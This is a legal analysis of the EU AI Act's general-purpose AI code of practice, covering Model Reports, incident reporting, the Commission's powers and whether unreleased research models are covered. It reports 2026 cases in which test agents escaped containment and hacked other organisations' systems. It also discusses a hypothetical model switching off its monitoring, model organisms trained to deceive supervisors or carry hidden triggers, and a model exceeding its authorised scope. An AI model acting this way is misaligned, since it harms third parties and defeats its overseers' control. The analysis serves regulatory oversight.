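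A document is "confirmed" once everyone who must approve it under the company's own rules has done so, and the five business days run from then. An update that waits a month for an executive's signature is not late under this rule, but a company that drags out its approvals could breach its duty to update the Framework without undue delay.

The chapter sets no waiting period for the AI Office to read the Model Report, and it gives the Office no power to approve or refuse a release. A company could submit the report and release the model to customers on the same day.

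The chapter also lets a company release the model first and send the full report up to 15 business days late, if the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company thinks the risks are acceptable, how it decided to proceed, and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape. The test results, security measures and outside evaluators' reports can follow.

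In the earlier example, the company releases its model on Monday 4 October 2027. If it uses the full delay, the AI Office might not see the test results until 25 October, when customers will have been using the model for three weeks. The company must still finish the full assessment before release, so only the paperwork should be late.

The AI Office must receive the report unredacted, unless national security laws that bind the company require redactions. Smaller companies may give less detail.

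### Internal use does not trigger a report

No measure in the chapter requires a company to report that its employees have started using a model. The second draft required a Model Report at that point, but the final text dropped the requirement. In the example, the engineers get access on 30 August 2027 and the company need not tell the AI Office about it until 4 October.

If a company makes a much stronger version of a model it has already released, it may have to update its Model Report, even if only staff use the new version. The AI Office would receive the update within five business days of confirmation, which could be weeks after staff began using it.

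Between the Framework and the release, the AI Office can ask for the records that Measure 10.1 requires, which cover the model's architecture, safety mitigations and evaluations, and the company's key decisions. The AI Office will know from the Article 52 notification that the model exists, but it may not know which questions to ask.

Employees are another possible source of information. The chapter's example indicators of a healthy risk culture include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy, and not retaliating against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. These are only examples, but EU whistleblower law applies separately.

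### What the Model Report reveals about development

The Model Report must describe the model's architecture, training method and training data, and explain how they differ from those of the company's other models on the market. It must also name the foreseeable conditions under which the company's argument that the risk is acceptable would no longer hold. If one of these conditions later occurs, the company must update the report, so writing them carefully gives the AI Office something specific to check.

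Measure 7.3(4) requires an account of the company's plans. In outline, the company has to describe:

- the techniques and assets it intends to use to develop the model further over the next six months, including other AI models
- how future versions and more advanced models may differ from its current ones in what they can do and how they tend to behave
- any new or substantially changed safeguards it intends to introduce for them

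Reports on released models are therefore the AI Office's main regular source of information about unreleased models. In the example, the October 2027 report would cover the developer's plans up to April 2028, when the next six-monthly update, with new plans, would normally be due.

The wording leaves some room for a company to say little. The six-month outlook covers further development of "the model", so it may not include a new pre-training run for a successor. The company would have to say how more advanced models may differ from its current ones, but not when it will train them or with how much computing power. Signatories and the AI Office also accept that information about future developments may change. Allowing for changes seems sensible, since companies would otherwise write as little as possible, but it makes it hard to tell an incomplete plan from one the company has changed.

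Measure 7.5 covers discoveries with consequences beyond the model itself. A signatory must give the AI Office the information it needs to understand whether developing, releasing or using the model materially changes the systemic risk landscape. Examples include scaling laws (regular relationships between quantities such as computing power and performance) that suggest new ways to make models more capable, and architectures that are much more efficient than existing ones. Signs that a model's written reasoning has become harder for people to follow also count, as do techniques that make it easier to spread training over several sites.

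These may be among a company's most valuable secrets. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission to keep them confidential, and the company can send its report through a secure channel that the AI Office specifies. The AI Office will still hold information from several competing developers in one place, so its security is important.

The interim report must cover Measure 7.5, so a company can delay this part until the release but no later. If the company in the example found a much more efficient training technique in March 2027, it could keep the discovery to itself until October.

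The public will see much less than the AI Office. A signatory has to publish summaries of its Framework and Model Reports only if doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier one.

### Reporting serious incidents

Commitment 9 requires signatories to track, document and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The deadline for the first report depends on the harm:

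| What the model directly or indirectly led to | First report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft of model weights, whether by people or by the model itself | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

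Weekends probably count, because the chapter sets these periods in "days" and uses "business days" elsewhere. Each period starts when the company knows, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved.

A company that monitors its models poorly may therefore get more time to report an incident, since it will learn later that its model was involved. Recital (j) of the chapter partly addresses this. Signatories recognise that the relevant information may be lost or overwritten by the time they discover an incident, so they must have a system for recording it beforehand. Measure 9.1 also requires them to check sources outside the company, such as media and police reports.

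The first report must cover the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model and its role, the company's response, and any recommendations to the authorities. A company that lacks some of this information must still report and record what is missing. The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report adds an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed.

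If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, the company may report them together, but the deadlines for the first one still apply. Near misses do not need their own report, but a company must include any pattern of them that seems connected to an incident. Reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

### Does this cover a model still under test?

The chapter's definition of a model's lifecycle includes development before release, and Measure 9.3 is not limited to models already on the market. Signatories have therefore promised to report incidents that a model causes during training or testing.

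The Act's own definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), is narrower in one respect. It covers an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

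The definition refers to systems and does not require them to be on the market. A model alone is not a system, but a model that testers have connected to tools and set to work on a task probably is.

The Act's definition of a serious incident does not list cybersecurity breaches. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a model that broke into a company's servers and looked around but did nothing else might not have caused a serious incident. Many breaches would still qualify because of their consequences. For example, if the model read personal data, the breach might infringe data protection law, which protects a fundamental right.

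The better reading is that signatories must report every serious cybersecurity breach. The five-day deadline would otherwise add little to the other deadlines, and signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in light of its purpose. A company that has not signed the code has a stronger argument that it need not report a breach that involves none of the four harms.

The other obstacle is the exclusion in Article 2(8). On the release reading, it means the Act does not require providers to report incidents during pre-release testing. Under Recital 115, providers should report serious incidents caused by a model's development or use, but a recital cannot override an article.

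The exception for testing in real-world conditions is a poor fit for models that escape by accident. The Act defines such testing as a temporary test of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather reliable data. A company whose model escapes by accident is not running that kind of test.

The dispute also matters for signatories, because the Commission fines companies for breaching the Act, not the code. If Article 55 does not apply, a signatory that failed to report a testing incident would have broken its commitment under the code but might face no penalty.

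### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, an agent used a previously unknown flaw to get from its test environment to the internet. It then reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for the solution to its test. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the intruders. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports a figure of more than 700 agents.

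Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own evaluation runs and found three cases in which Claude models had reached other organisations' production systems. A configuration error had left the test environments connected to the internet. Hardwareluxx reports that the models got in through weak passwords and unprotected access points, not through new flaws.

Other developers had incidents too. In a speech on 9 October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, also mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

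The OpenAI and Anthropic cases look like serious cybersecurity breaches under Measure 9.3, which must be reported within five days. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack. Its first report to the AI Office would then have been due by 25 July, and an update by 22 August unless it had resolved the incident by then. Anthropic's five days would have started when its review found the cases, even though the earliest dated from April.

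It is harder to say whether the Act required those reports, because that depends partly on the harm. Hardwareluxx reports that the attack did not affect other customer-facing models and datasets on Hugging Face. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that it did affect customers in the EU. Both could be true if the attack harmed something other than hosted models and data, such as account information.

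It also depends on which models were under test. OpenAI has said that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role (Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). The Anadolu Agency reported in July that Anthropic named Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. If any of these models was already on the EU market when the incident happened, the exclusion for work before release would not cover it. In the Commission's view, the exclusion would also not cover an internal version from the same pre-training run as a released model. The legal argument over "pre-release testing" may therefore apply to only some of the incidents.

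### Did the companies report them?

On 31 July, a Commission official said both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The official expected more information from both and left open whether the Commission would follow up formally. When asked on 9 November, Virkkunen said the companies had reported such incidents to the AI Office.

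She also said the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and she said companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. ECO quotes her as extending this criticism to companies other than OpenAI and Anthropic.

These statements are good evidence that the two companies reported at least their best-known incidents. They don't show whether the reports were complete, or whether they met the five-day deadline, since neither the official nor Virkkunen gave dates. The report that Measure 9.2 describes also goes beyond telling an official about an incident, because it includes the chain of events and the model's role. The Commission treats such reports as confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

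Virkkunen remarked that companies do not know what their agents do, and that may be the more serious problem. Shorter deadlines would not help with an incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic apparently found its three cases only because it went back through old test records after OpenAI's incident.

### What the Commission can do

The Commission's powers over model providers are in Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act.

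Under Article 91, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. According to Mondaq, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it wants, set a deadline and warn of possible fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board. It can do this when the information it has received is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.

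Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 10 billion could be fined up to EUR 300 million. The 7% that The Indian Express mentions is the highest maximum in the Act and does not apply to the duties of model providers.

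The Commission can fine a provider for breaching those duties, ignoring a request for information, refusing access for an evaluation or disregarding a request for corrective action. It must take commitments under the code into account when it sets the amount. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Do these powers reach an unreleased model?

*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) lists evaluating models before release among the Commission's new powers. The text of the Act makes this less certain, because all four articles concern providers, and a company becomes one only by placing a model on the market.

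This obstacle is smaller for the large developers because they already sell models in the EU. The Commission can ask them for any information it needs to assess their compliance, which may include facts about an unreleased model. If a research model escapes from a test environment that the company also uses for its commercial models, the escape is evidence of how well the company tests and protects those models. This is probably the strongest basis for asking OpenAI about its research model, because it applies even if the Act does not cover that model.

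The power to evaluate is harder to extend to unreleased models. It applies to "the general-purpose AI model concerned", and if the Act does not yet impose duties for an unreleased model, the AI Office has no compliance to assess. If the duties begin during training, the AI Office could evaluate the model once they apply.

Apart from requiring notification, the Commission has little power over a company with no model on the EU market. It cannot withdraw or recall a model that nobody has received. After an evaluation, it could ask for safeguards, which might include changes to training, but Article 93 does not mention stopping a training run.

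The Commission seems to have taken a position between the training and release readings. Bot Mutiny quotes an unnamed official who told Euronews, "We won't enforce in the testing phase." The official added that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes the testing environment and then affects the EU market, as in the Hugging Face case. The Commission reportedly compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

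Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" does not apply to development and testing, and that treating an escaped agent as one that its developer had put into service is "a bit of a stretch".

Scannell's objection is strong as far as the definitions go. A company that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone, let alone commercially. An impact on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but not a test for whether the Act applies.

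The Commission has a better argument in the wording of Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development activity. Breaking into another company's servers is arguably none of these, whatever the company running the test intended. On that reading, the exclusion would not cover the break-in itself, but the Commission would still have to show that the company running the test was the model's provider.

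The official's anonymous comment to a journalist does not change the guidelines. But if the AI Office really doesn't enforce during testing, it would have to wait until a model got out before acting against a company whose weak test environments made a leak likely.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent two groups of requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training content. The other concerned safety and security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models on the market.

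The Commission did not name the recipients of the safety requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which draws on reporting by Euractiv, says the Commission did not send them to every provider because it was already in close dialogue with some. Kleine Zeitung's *KI-Wettlauf auf Kosten der Sicherheit* reports that the Commission had asked all the large developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The two accounts may describe different stages.

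Most of the Commission's questions concerned released models, but at least one also covered development. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that the Commission asked whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

Virkkunen told journalists that the Act obliges providers of very capable models to use outside experts for testing. The code does require this, with two exceptions, but recital 114 of the Act allows internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. A company that has not signed the code could dispute that it must use outside experts.

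On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the hacks. According to Bot Mutiny's account of the article, the AI Office had sent the requests because it found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. But on 9 November, Virkkunen said that the companies had answered the first, general requests and that the AI Office had sent specific questions about the incidents on 6 November. The October report may have combined the general requests with the specific questions, which had not yet been sent.

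The Commission's November questions are the clearest sign of how far it thinks it can go. It asked OpenAI and Anthropic about all instances in which models had breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment and security as a result, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. "All instances" includes incidents with no effect in Europe. The question about effects on the EU matches the official's theory of when the Act applies, so the answers could decide which incidents the Commission pursues.

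The scientific panel contributed questions to these requests. Its members, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026, include Yoshua Bengio, one of the safety chapter's chairs.

Hardwareluxx reported in October that the legal form of the requests to the two companies was not public. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request about an AI system, as opposed to a model, although it can be fined for a misleading answer. If the AI Office based some questions on its powers over systems, the companies may have been free to decline them.

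The Commission's account of 25 November mentions no finding of a breach and no fine. Virkkunen has said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission can open investigations later. A decision on the summer's incidents would probably go to court, which would have to deal with Article 2(8) directly.

### The Digital Omnibus and the future of the code

The July 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, changed little of this. The National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes them as mainly postponing the rules for high-risk AI systems and simplifying some procedures, while leaving the Act's core requirements as they were. The most relevant change widens the AI Office's remit, so the same officials would deal with an agent and the model behind it once the company puts the agent on the market or into service.

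Under Article 56 of the Act, the AI Office is expected to encourage and facilitate reviews of the code, particularly as European standards emerge. The European Commission has announced no revision on its page about the code. For now, signatories can use the Signatory Taskforce to discuss how to apply the chapter, but the taskforce cannot rewrite it. Only a revision could clearly settle whether a cybersecurity breach counts as a serious incident under the code, or require a company to report when it starts using a new model internally.

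## Does a research model that is never released fall under the code?

AI companies train many models that no customer will ever use. Some are small experiments to test an idea about training, while others are as large as a commercial model and help build one. If a company keeps a model purely for research and never uses it in everyday work, the model is probably outside Article 55 of the AI Act. Under the code, a signatory should take the model into account in its Framework but probably does not have to give the AI Office a full assessment or a Model Report, although some of the code's wording suggests broader duties.

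That answer is much less certain if the research model comes from the same pre-training run as a product, or if the company uses the model's output to build a product.

### The argument that the code covers research models

Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must write its Framework for the models it is "developing, making available on the market, and/or using". Because of the "and/or", development alone seems to be enough. The glossary in Samwald and colleagues supports this, since it defines use of a model as use "by the Signatory or other actors" and does not mention customers.

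Other parts of the chapter concern what happens inside the company. The security duties last until the company publishes a model's weights or securely deletes them. One of the four specified risks is loss of control, and its listed causes include a model that autonomously creates or improves other AI models. A research model could do that on the company's own servers without any customers. In recital (g), signatories also recognise that they should consider the "research and development trajectories of models" when identifying systemic risks.

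Recital (i) favours the reading that does more to reduce systemic risk. A thief can do as much harm with a very capable research model as with a commercial one, so the chapter's purpose supports covering both.

These passages are good evidence that the drafters were thinking about more than product launches, but weaker evidence that a signatory must apply all ten commitments to every research model. Measure 1.1 determines what a company considers when it writes a single document for all its models, and does not by itself require a separate assessment of each one.

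Whether research models count affects the Framework's forecasts, which start from the highest risk tier that "any of their existing models" has reached. Suppose a company sells a model at its second cyber tier and has a research model at its third. If research models count, the company has to forecast when it will reach the fourth tier. Otherwise, it has to forecast when it will have a third-tier model, which it already has. Counting the research model is clearly more sensible here, and it adds only a few lines to the company's Framework.

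### The argument that it does not

The chapter's stated objective is to help companies show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55 of the Act. In recital (b), signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The European Commission similarly describes codes of practice as measures that providers may use to meet their obligations under those two articles. If Article 55 imposes no duty for a particular model, there is nothing under that article for the code to help the company comply with.

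The definitions support the same conclusion. In the chapter, "model" means a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk, and Article 3(63) of the Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market". A company could therefore argue that its research model is not a "model" under the chapter. The AI Office would gain little by citing recital (i) in response, because the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading of the chapter, including one based on its purpose.

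Most of the chapter's timetable also depends on the release date, including the deadlines for the full assessment and the Model Report and the ten-year period for keeping records. If the company never releases the model, those deadlines never fall due and the ten-year period never starts.

The Commission's choice of threshold gives a little more support to the view that pure research models fall outside the Act, at least when universities and non-profits make them. In April 2025, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines* proposed presuming that a model was general-purpose at 10^22 operations. The final guidelines raised the threshold to 10^23. The Commission explained that non-commercial groups had trained several of its earlier reference models only for research, and that such models were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. This is weaker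 evidence about a commercial laboratory's research model trained with a hundred times as much compute.

### How far the Article 3(63) exclusion goes

Taken literally, Article 3(63) excludes every unreleased model, because a company is still developing a model until the day it goes on sale. Much of the chapter would then have no "model" to apply to, including signatories' commitments to test models during training and finish a full assessment before release, and the duty to notify the Commission before training ends. A court would probably avoid this result by reading the exclusion more narrowly for models intended for release.

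The same argument does not extend to a model that will never be released, because the pre-release measures would still apply to plenty of others even if they excluded pure research models.

A company that never releases a model is not its provider, because a provider is someone who places a model on the market. This would be true even if the model counted as a general-purpose model. A supporter of coverage could fairly argue from the grammar that it does, since "before they are placed on the market" describes a period that ends in release, and a model the company will never release has no such period.

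The more important limit is that Recital 97 confines the exclusion to models used for the "sole purpose" of research, development and prototyping. If engineers also use a research model to write code for the company's products, the company can no longer rely on that wording. Whether such internal use brings the model under the code is a separate question.

The Act has two other exclusions for research, and they differ in scope and duration:

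| Provision | What it excludes | When the exclusion ends |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(63) | Models in use for research, development or prototyping | When the company places the model on the market |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development activity on a model or system | When the model or system reaches the market or goes into service |
| Article 2(6) | Models and systems made and used only for scientific research, and their output | No set date, but the company loses it if the model gets another purpose |

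### What the drafts did about unreleased models

Only the second draft of the code had a separate step for internal deployment. That step would have covered models that staff worked with, but it might not have covered a model that five researchers were testing on an isolated cluster, since running experiments on a model is not obviously the same as deploying it.

A company could argue that, by dropping this step, the drafters decided not to cover models that stay inside the company. The omission is weak evidence for that, because the final text still mentions development and use in Measure 1.1 and Commitment 4. It does suggest that the drafters did not want internal deployment alone to trigger a full assessment. If so, they probably did not want one for a model that nobody had deployed.

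### Can a signatory promise more than the Act requires?

The chapter's objectives suggest that the drafters did not intend it to cover models for which the Act imposes no duty. A company can promise more than the law demands, and the chapter already goes further than the Act in places, for example by requiring outside evaluators where recital 114 would allow internal testing. But such additions concern how a provider carries out a duty it already has. Extending the chapter to models without such a duty would be a bigger step, and the drafters could easily have written it down if they had intended it.

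Even if signatories had promised to apply the code to unreleased research models, the AI Office would struggle to enforce that promise, since the Commission can fine companies only for breaching the Act. The Commission could decide that a company was no longer following the code and ask it to show compliance in some other way, but only for models that the Act covers. The most realistic consequence is probably that the AI Office might treat carelessness with research models as evidence of how the company handles its products.

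A company can also extend its commitments to research models through its own Framework, because signatories undertake to implement the processes their Frameworks describe. If a Framework requires tests on "every model we train above 10^24 operations", the company has committed to testing research models of that size. When it later reviews the Framework, it has to record any instances in which it did not follow it and give reasons. A company that wants to exclude research models would do better to say so in its Framework and justify it than to leave the wording vague.

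### What a research model can reveal about a released one

An unreleased research model can also matter indirectly, if it is similar to a model that is released. When a signatory identifies the risks of a model it plans to release, Measure 2.1 requires it to consider relevant information about "similar models". The glossary defines these as general-purpose models that the signatory assumes, based on public or private information, to have materially similar capabilities, propensities and affordances. A near miss involving a similar model can also be a reason to update the Model Report on a released model.

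If a company's research model tries to switch off the monitoring software during an experiment, and the company sells a model with similar abilities and training, it has learned something about the risk of losing control of its product. The company would have trouble calling its assessment of the product state of the art if it left out the experiment.

"Similar model" should be read in light of its purpose to include unreleased research models, because the duty in question concerns the released model, which the Act clearly covers. A company could object that the term also depends on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which would exclude research models. But that reading would oddly require a signatory to consider what it knew about a competitor's product while letting it ignore its own experiments.

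### The exclusion for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any AI system or model "specifically developed" and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, along with its output. A company relying on Article 3(63) has to show that its model is not yet on the market. Article 2(6) would also let the company use the model regularly, as long as that use was scientific.

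In *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, a chapter for a legal commentary on the Act, Pistillo (2026) reads this exclusion narrowly. To him, "specifically" and "sole" suggest that the developer must have made the model for scientific research and must use it for nothing else. Recital 25 supports this reading, since under it any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. On this reading, a company that gives its general-purpose chatbot to chemists has not created a scientific model.

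Recital 109 has broader wording, referring to people who "develop or use" models for scientific research, so using an ordinary model for science might seem to be enough. Pistillo rejects this reading because a recital cannot depart from the article it accompanies, citing a long line of Court of Justice judgments.

The same rule weakens some arguments for covering research models. It also limits how far a company can rely on recital 97, although that recital mostly explains the wording of Article 3(63) and does not contradict it.

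It is unresolved whether the exclusion in Article 2(6) applies when a company builds a special scientific system around a general-purpose model, because the article refers to systems "or" models. Pistillo thinks the exclusion could apply to the system, or perhaps to whichever of the two was purpose-built. The chapter on Article 2 in the same commentary gives a different reading. For a model with systemic risk, the cautious assumption is that the model itself must be purpose-built to qualify, because Article 55 regulates the model and not the system around it.

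### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define "scientific" research, and the term is hard to apply at an AI company, where most research is meant to improve its models sooner or later. Recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which stays outside the Act only until the resulting model or system reaches the market or goes into service.

Pistillo looks for the difference between scientific and product-oriented research in the EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, which makes a similar distinction and has lighter rules for scientific research. REACH defines scientific research as experiments, analysis or research under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. Guidance from the European Chemicals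 Agency gives scaling up a production process in a pilot plant as an example.

He draws two tests for scientific work from this, scale and purpose. The work must happen in a laboratory under controlled conditions, and it must not aim to improve the company's products, the capabilities of its models or its training methods.

His clearest examples of scientific research are "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the behaviour. In one experiment, researchers planted a hidden trigger in a model and checked whether safety training removed the behaviour it triggered. He also includes research on the internal workings of models. OpenAI, for instance, trained models similar to the now outdated GPT-2 but forced most of their weights to zero, which made their calculations easier to follow. His last example, a Google DeepMind and Howard Hughes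 Medical Institute model that simulates how a fruit fly walks and flies, is unrelated to AI safety.

He puts training methods that fix weaknesses in existing AI systems on the other side of the line, along with work on getting more computation out of the same chips. Both could be excellent science, but their purpose is to improve the company's products or how it makes them.

### How well the chemicals comparison works

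Pistillo himself doubts how far the comparison goes, because some scientific projects are enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider and the Human Brain Project. If advanced AI is to help with research on that scale, a rule that only small experiments count as science would exclude work that the EU wants to encourage. The EU's data protection regulation does not mention scale when it describes scientific research. Its recital 159 interprets the term broadly, to include technological development, applied research and privately funded research.

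That recital would help AI companies considerably if courts followed it, because "technological development" describes most of what they do. But the chapter on Article 2 in the same commentary is more critical of the comparison with data protection law. The comparison needs care because the data protection regulation still applies to research in most respects and only relaxes some rules, whereas Article 2(6) removes a model from the AI Act altogether. A broad definition of research would therefore do more damage under the AI Act.

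A model's purpose can also be hard to judge. Pistillo gives the example of an AI model that devises a new training method, which the company then adopts for its next generation of models. The work might have looked like pure science when it began. He cites Van Eecke and Regenhardt, who raise the same doubt about projects with both scientific and practical uses. He also allows that "scientific research" in Article 2(6) may refer to scientific projects more generally, and not to research on AI at all.

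Purpose still seems a better test than scale, because the article itself uses the word "purpose". Size could then serve as evidence of purpose, since a company that uses 5×10^25 operations to train a model will find it hard to convince anyone that it had no commercial aim. Within the scale test, "controlled conditions" deserves the most weight. Under REACH, the phrase means measures to limit the exposure of people and the environment, and for an AI model it would mean effective isolation. In the summer of 2026, test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic failed to contain the models inside them, so a company cannot simply assume that its experiments meet this condition.

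### A small model built to study misbehaviour

Suppose a company trains a small language model from scratch with 2×10^21 operations and rewards it for lying to its supervisors, so that researchers can see which tests detect the lying. The model uses one fiftieth of the compute at which the Commission normally considers a model general-purpose, and one five-thousandth of the systemic-risk threshold, so it is almost certainly not a general-purpose model. Even if it were, the company could rely on Article 3(63), and Article 2(6) also fits the model very well. There is very little doubt that it falls outside the Act and the code.

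The exclusion for research before release no longer applies if the researchers start from the company's commercial model, because under the Commission's one-model rule their deliberately dishonest copy counts as a version of a model already on the market. They often need to use that model because small models may not misbehave in the same ways as large ones.

The company could still invoke Article 2(6) by arguing that it made this copy only for science. But if the copy is legally the same model as the product, it is hard to say that the company developed it "specifically" for research. The guidelines define the lifecycle broadly and do not address this conflict.

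A damaged copy that six researchers use on an isolated machine would not need its own Model Report, and the company would probably not have to assess it separately. The glossary refers to the versions that together make up a model's systemic risk, particularly the most advanced ones, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use. The damaged copy would rarely add much to that risk. The company should still protect its weights like those of the original, because a thief could retrain the copy.

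Measure 3.2 lists model organisms among the methods for evaluating a model. If a signatory uses the experiment to evaluate its commercial model, the results belong in that model's documentation, and in its Model Report if they help to explain the risk. The code probably covers the research copy itself as one version of a larger model, with few extra duties. It is reasonably certain that the Commission takes this position, but less certain that a court would agree.

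### A large model used only to produce training data

Suppose a company trains a large model with 6×10^25 operations and never offers it to anyone. The company uses it only to generate examples, solutions and explanations for training a smaller model, which it sells in the EU. Engineers often call the first model the teacher and the second the student.

The teacher is far above the systemic-risk threshold and could be the company's most dangerous model. Article 2(6) probably does not exempt it. Under Pistillo's test, producing data for a commercial model is product-oriented work, and advancing science is not plausibly the teacher's "sole purpose".

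The company has a better argument under Article 3(63), because the teacher model is used only for development. The AI Office could answer that the exclusion covers only the development of the model itself, and that a model producing data every day for another product is already in commercial use. Both readings fit the text, but the word "prototyping" and the phrase "before they are placed on the market" slightly favour the AI Office, since they describe a model that is not yet finished.

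Even if the exclusion does not apply, the company becomes the teacher's provider only once it has placed the teacher on the market, and it has supplied the teacher to no one. But the Commission has broadened its position on what counts as placing on the market. The nine examples in the AI Office's consultation all involved making a model or a product available to others. The final guidelines, as Pistillo reports, also include a model "used for internal processes". Recital 97 exempts internal processes only if they are not essential to a product or service for third parties. The student could hardly exist without the teacher's data, so this exemption may not cover the teacher.

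The Commission's position on distillation is unclear. If a student model counted as a later version of its unreleased teacher, selling the student would also place the teacher on the market. The student seems unlikely to count as a later version if it had its own large pre-training run, because the consultation treated a model from another such run as distinct, and under the final guidelines each lifecycle starts with such a run.

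The Commission would therefore probably regard the teacher as covered, but the chance that the Court of Justice would agree is close to even. This is the least certain of the three cases. The answer also depends on where the company runs the teacher, because the Act's definitions require use or supply in the Union, and Pistillo notes that it is unclear how courts will interpret that condition.

The code much more clearly applies to the student. Its Model Report must describe its training method and data, so the AI Office should learn that the teacher exists. The company may cover both models in one report if it cannot explain the assessment of one without the other. It must also check the student's training data for signs of tampering, including data from a teacher that someone had interfered with.

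The computing power used to generate the data can make the student a model with systemic risk too. If the company pre-trains the student with 6×10^24 operations and spends another 5×10^24 having the teacher generate non-public data for it, the total of 1.1×10^25 exceeds the threshold, even without counting the teacher's own training.

### A cancelled release

OpenAI has reportedly shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October 2026. According to Reuters, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI began rolling out an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

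The names GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra suggest but do not prove that both models come from the same large pre-training run. If they do, the European Commission would treat GPT-6.1 Astra, despite its cancelled release, as a further stage of a model already on the market, since the guidelines describe a model as the same throughout its "development, market availability, and use". Any further training of the shared base would also be part of the lifecycle. The exclusions for work before release would not help OpenAI, because the relevant release would be GPT-6 Astra's.

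In its April 2025 consultation, the AI Office proposed a different rule, under which a provider's own changes to its model could create a distinct model if they significantly changed its systemic risk. The AI Office would have presumed this when the changes used more than about 3×10^24 operations, a third of the systemic-risk threshold. For example, a developer that pre-trained a base model with 5×10^25 operations and then used 4×10^24 for reinforcement learning would have been presumed to have a new model, even though it had added only 8% more compute. If the developer had then cancelled the release, the new model would never have been on the market.

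The final guidelines closed this route by applying the one-third test only to other companies that modify a model. OpenAI could still challenge the rule in court. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models may be "modified or fine-tuned into new models", and it does not limit this to modifications by someone else. The Commission would reply that a provider could otherwise take its strongest versions out of the Act by training them for longer and not releasing them. That is a strong argument based on the Act's purpose, but the guidelines do not bind the Court.

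If the models share a base, the Act and the code probably cover GPT-6.1 Astra. The Commission would almost certainly take this view, and it is fairly likely to survive in court. OpenAI would have to keep the weights secure, report serious incidents and consider whether the test results undermined its reasons for calling the risks of GPT-6 Astra acceptable. If GPT-6 Astra was on the EU market from 3 September and remains among OpenAI's most capable models there, an updated Model Report would normally be due by early March 2027 and would have to describe the plans for further development.

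If GPT-6.1 Astra came from a separate pre-training run, it would be legally much closer to a pure research model. OpenAI would never have placed it on the market, and the Commission would have to argue that the duties began during training and continued after the cancellation. The text of the Act gives that argument little support. The test results could still matter under the code, because GPT-6 Astra is probably a similar model, and it would be hard to defend a risk assessment of GPT-6 Astra that ignored GPT-6.1 Astra's failure to stay within its authorised scope.

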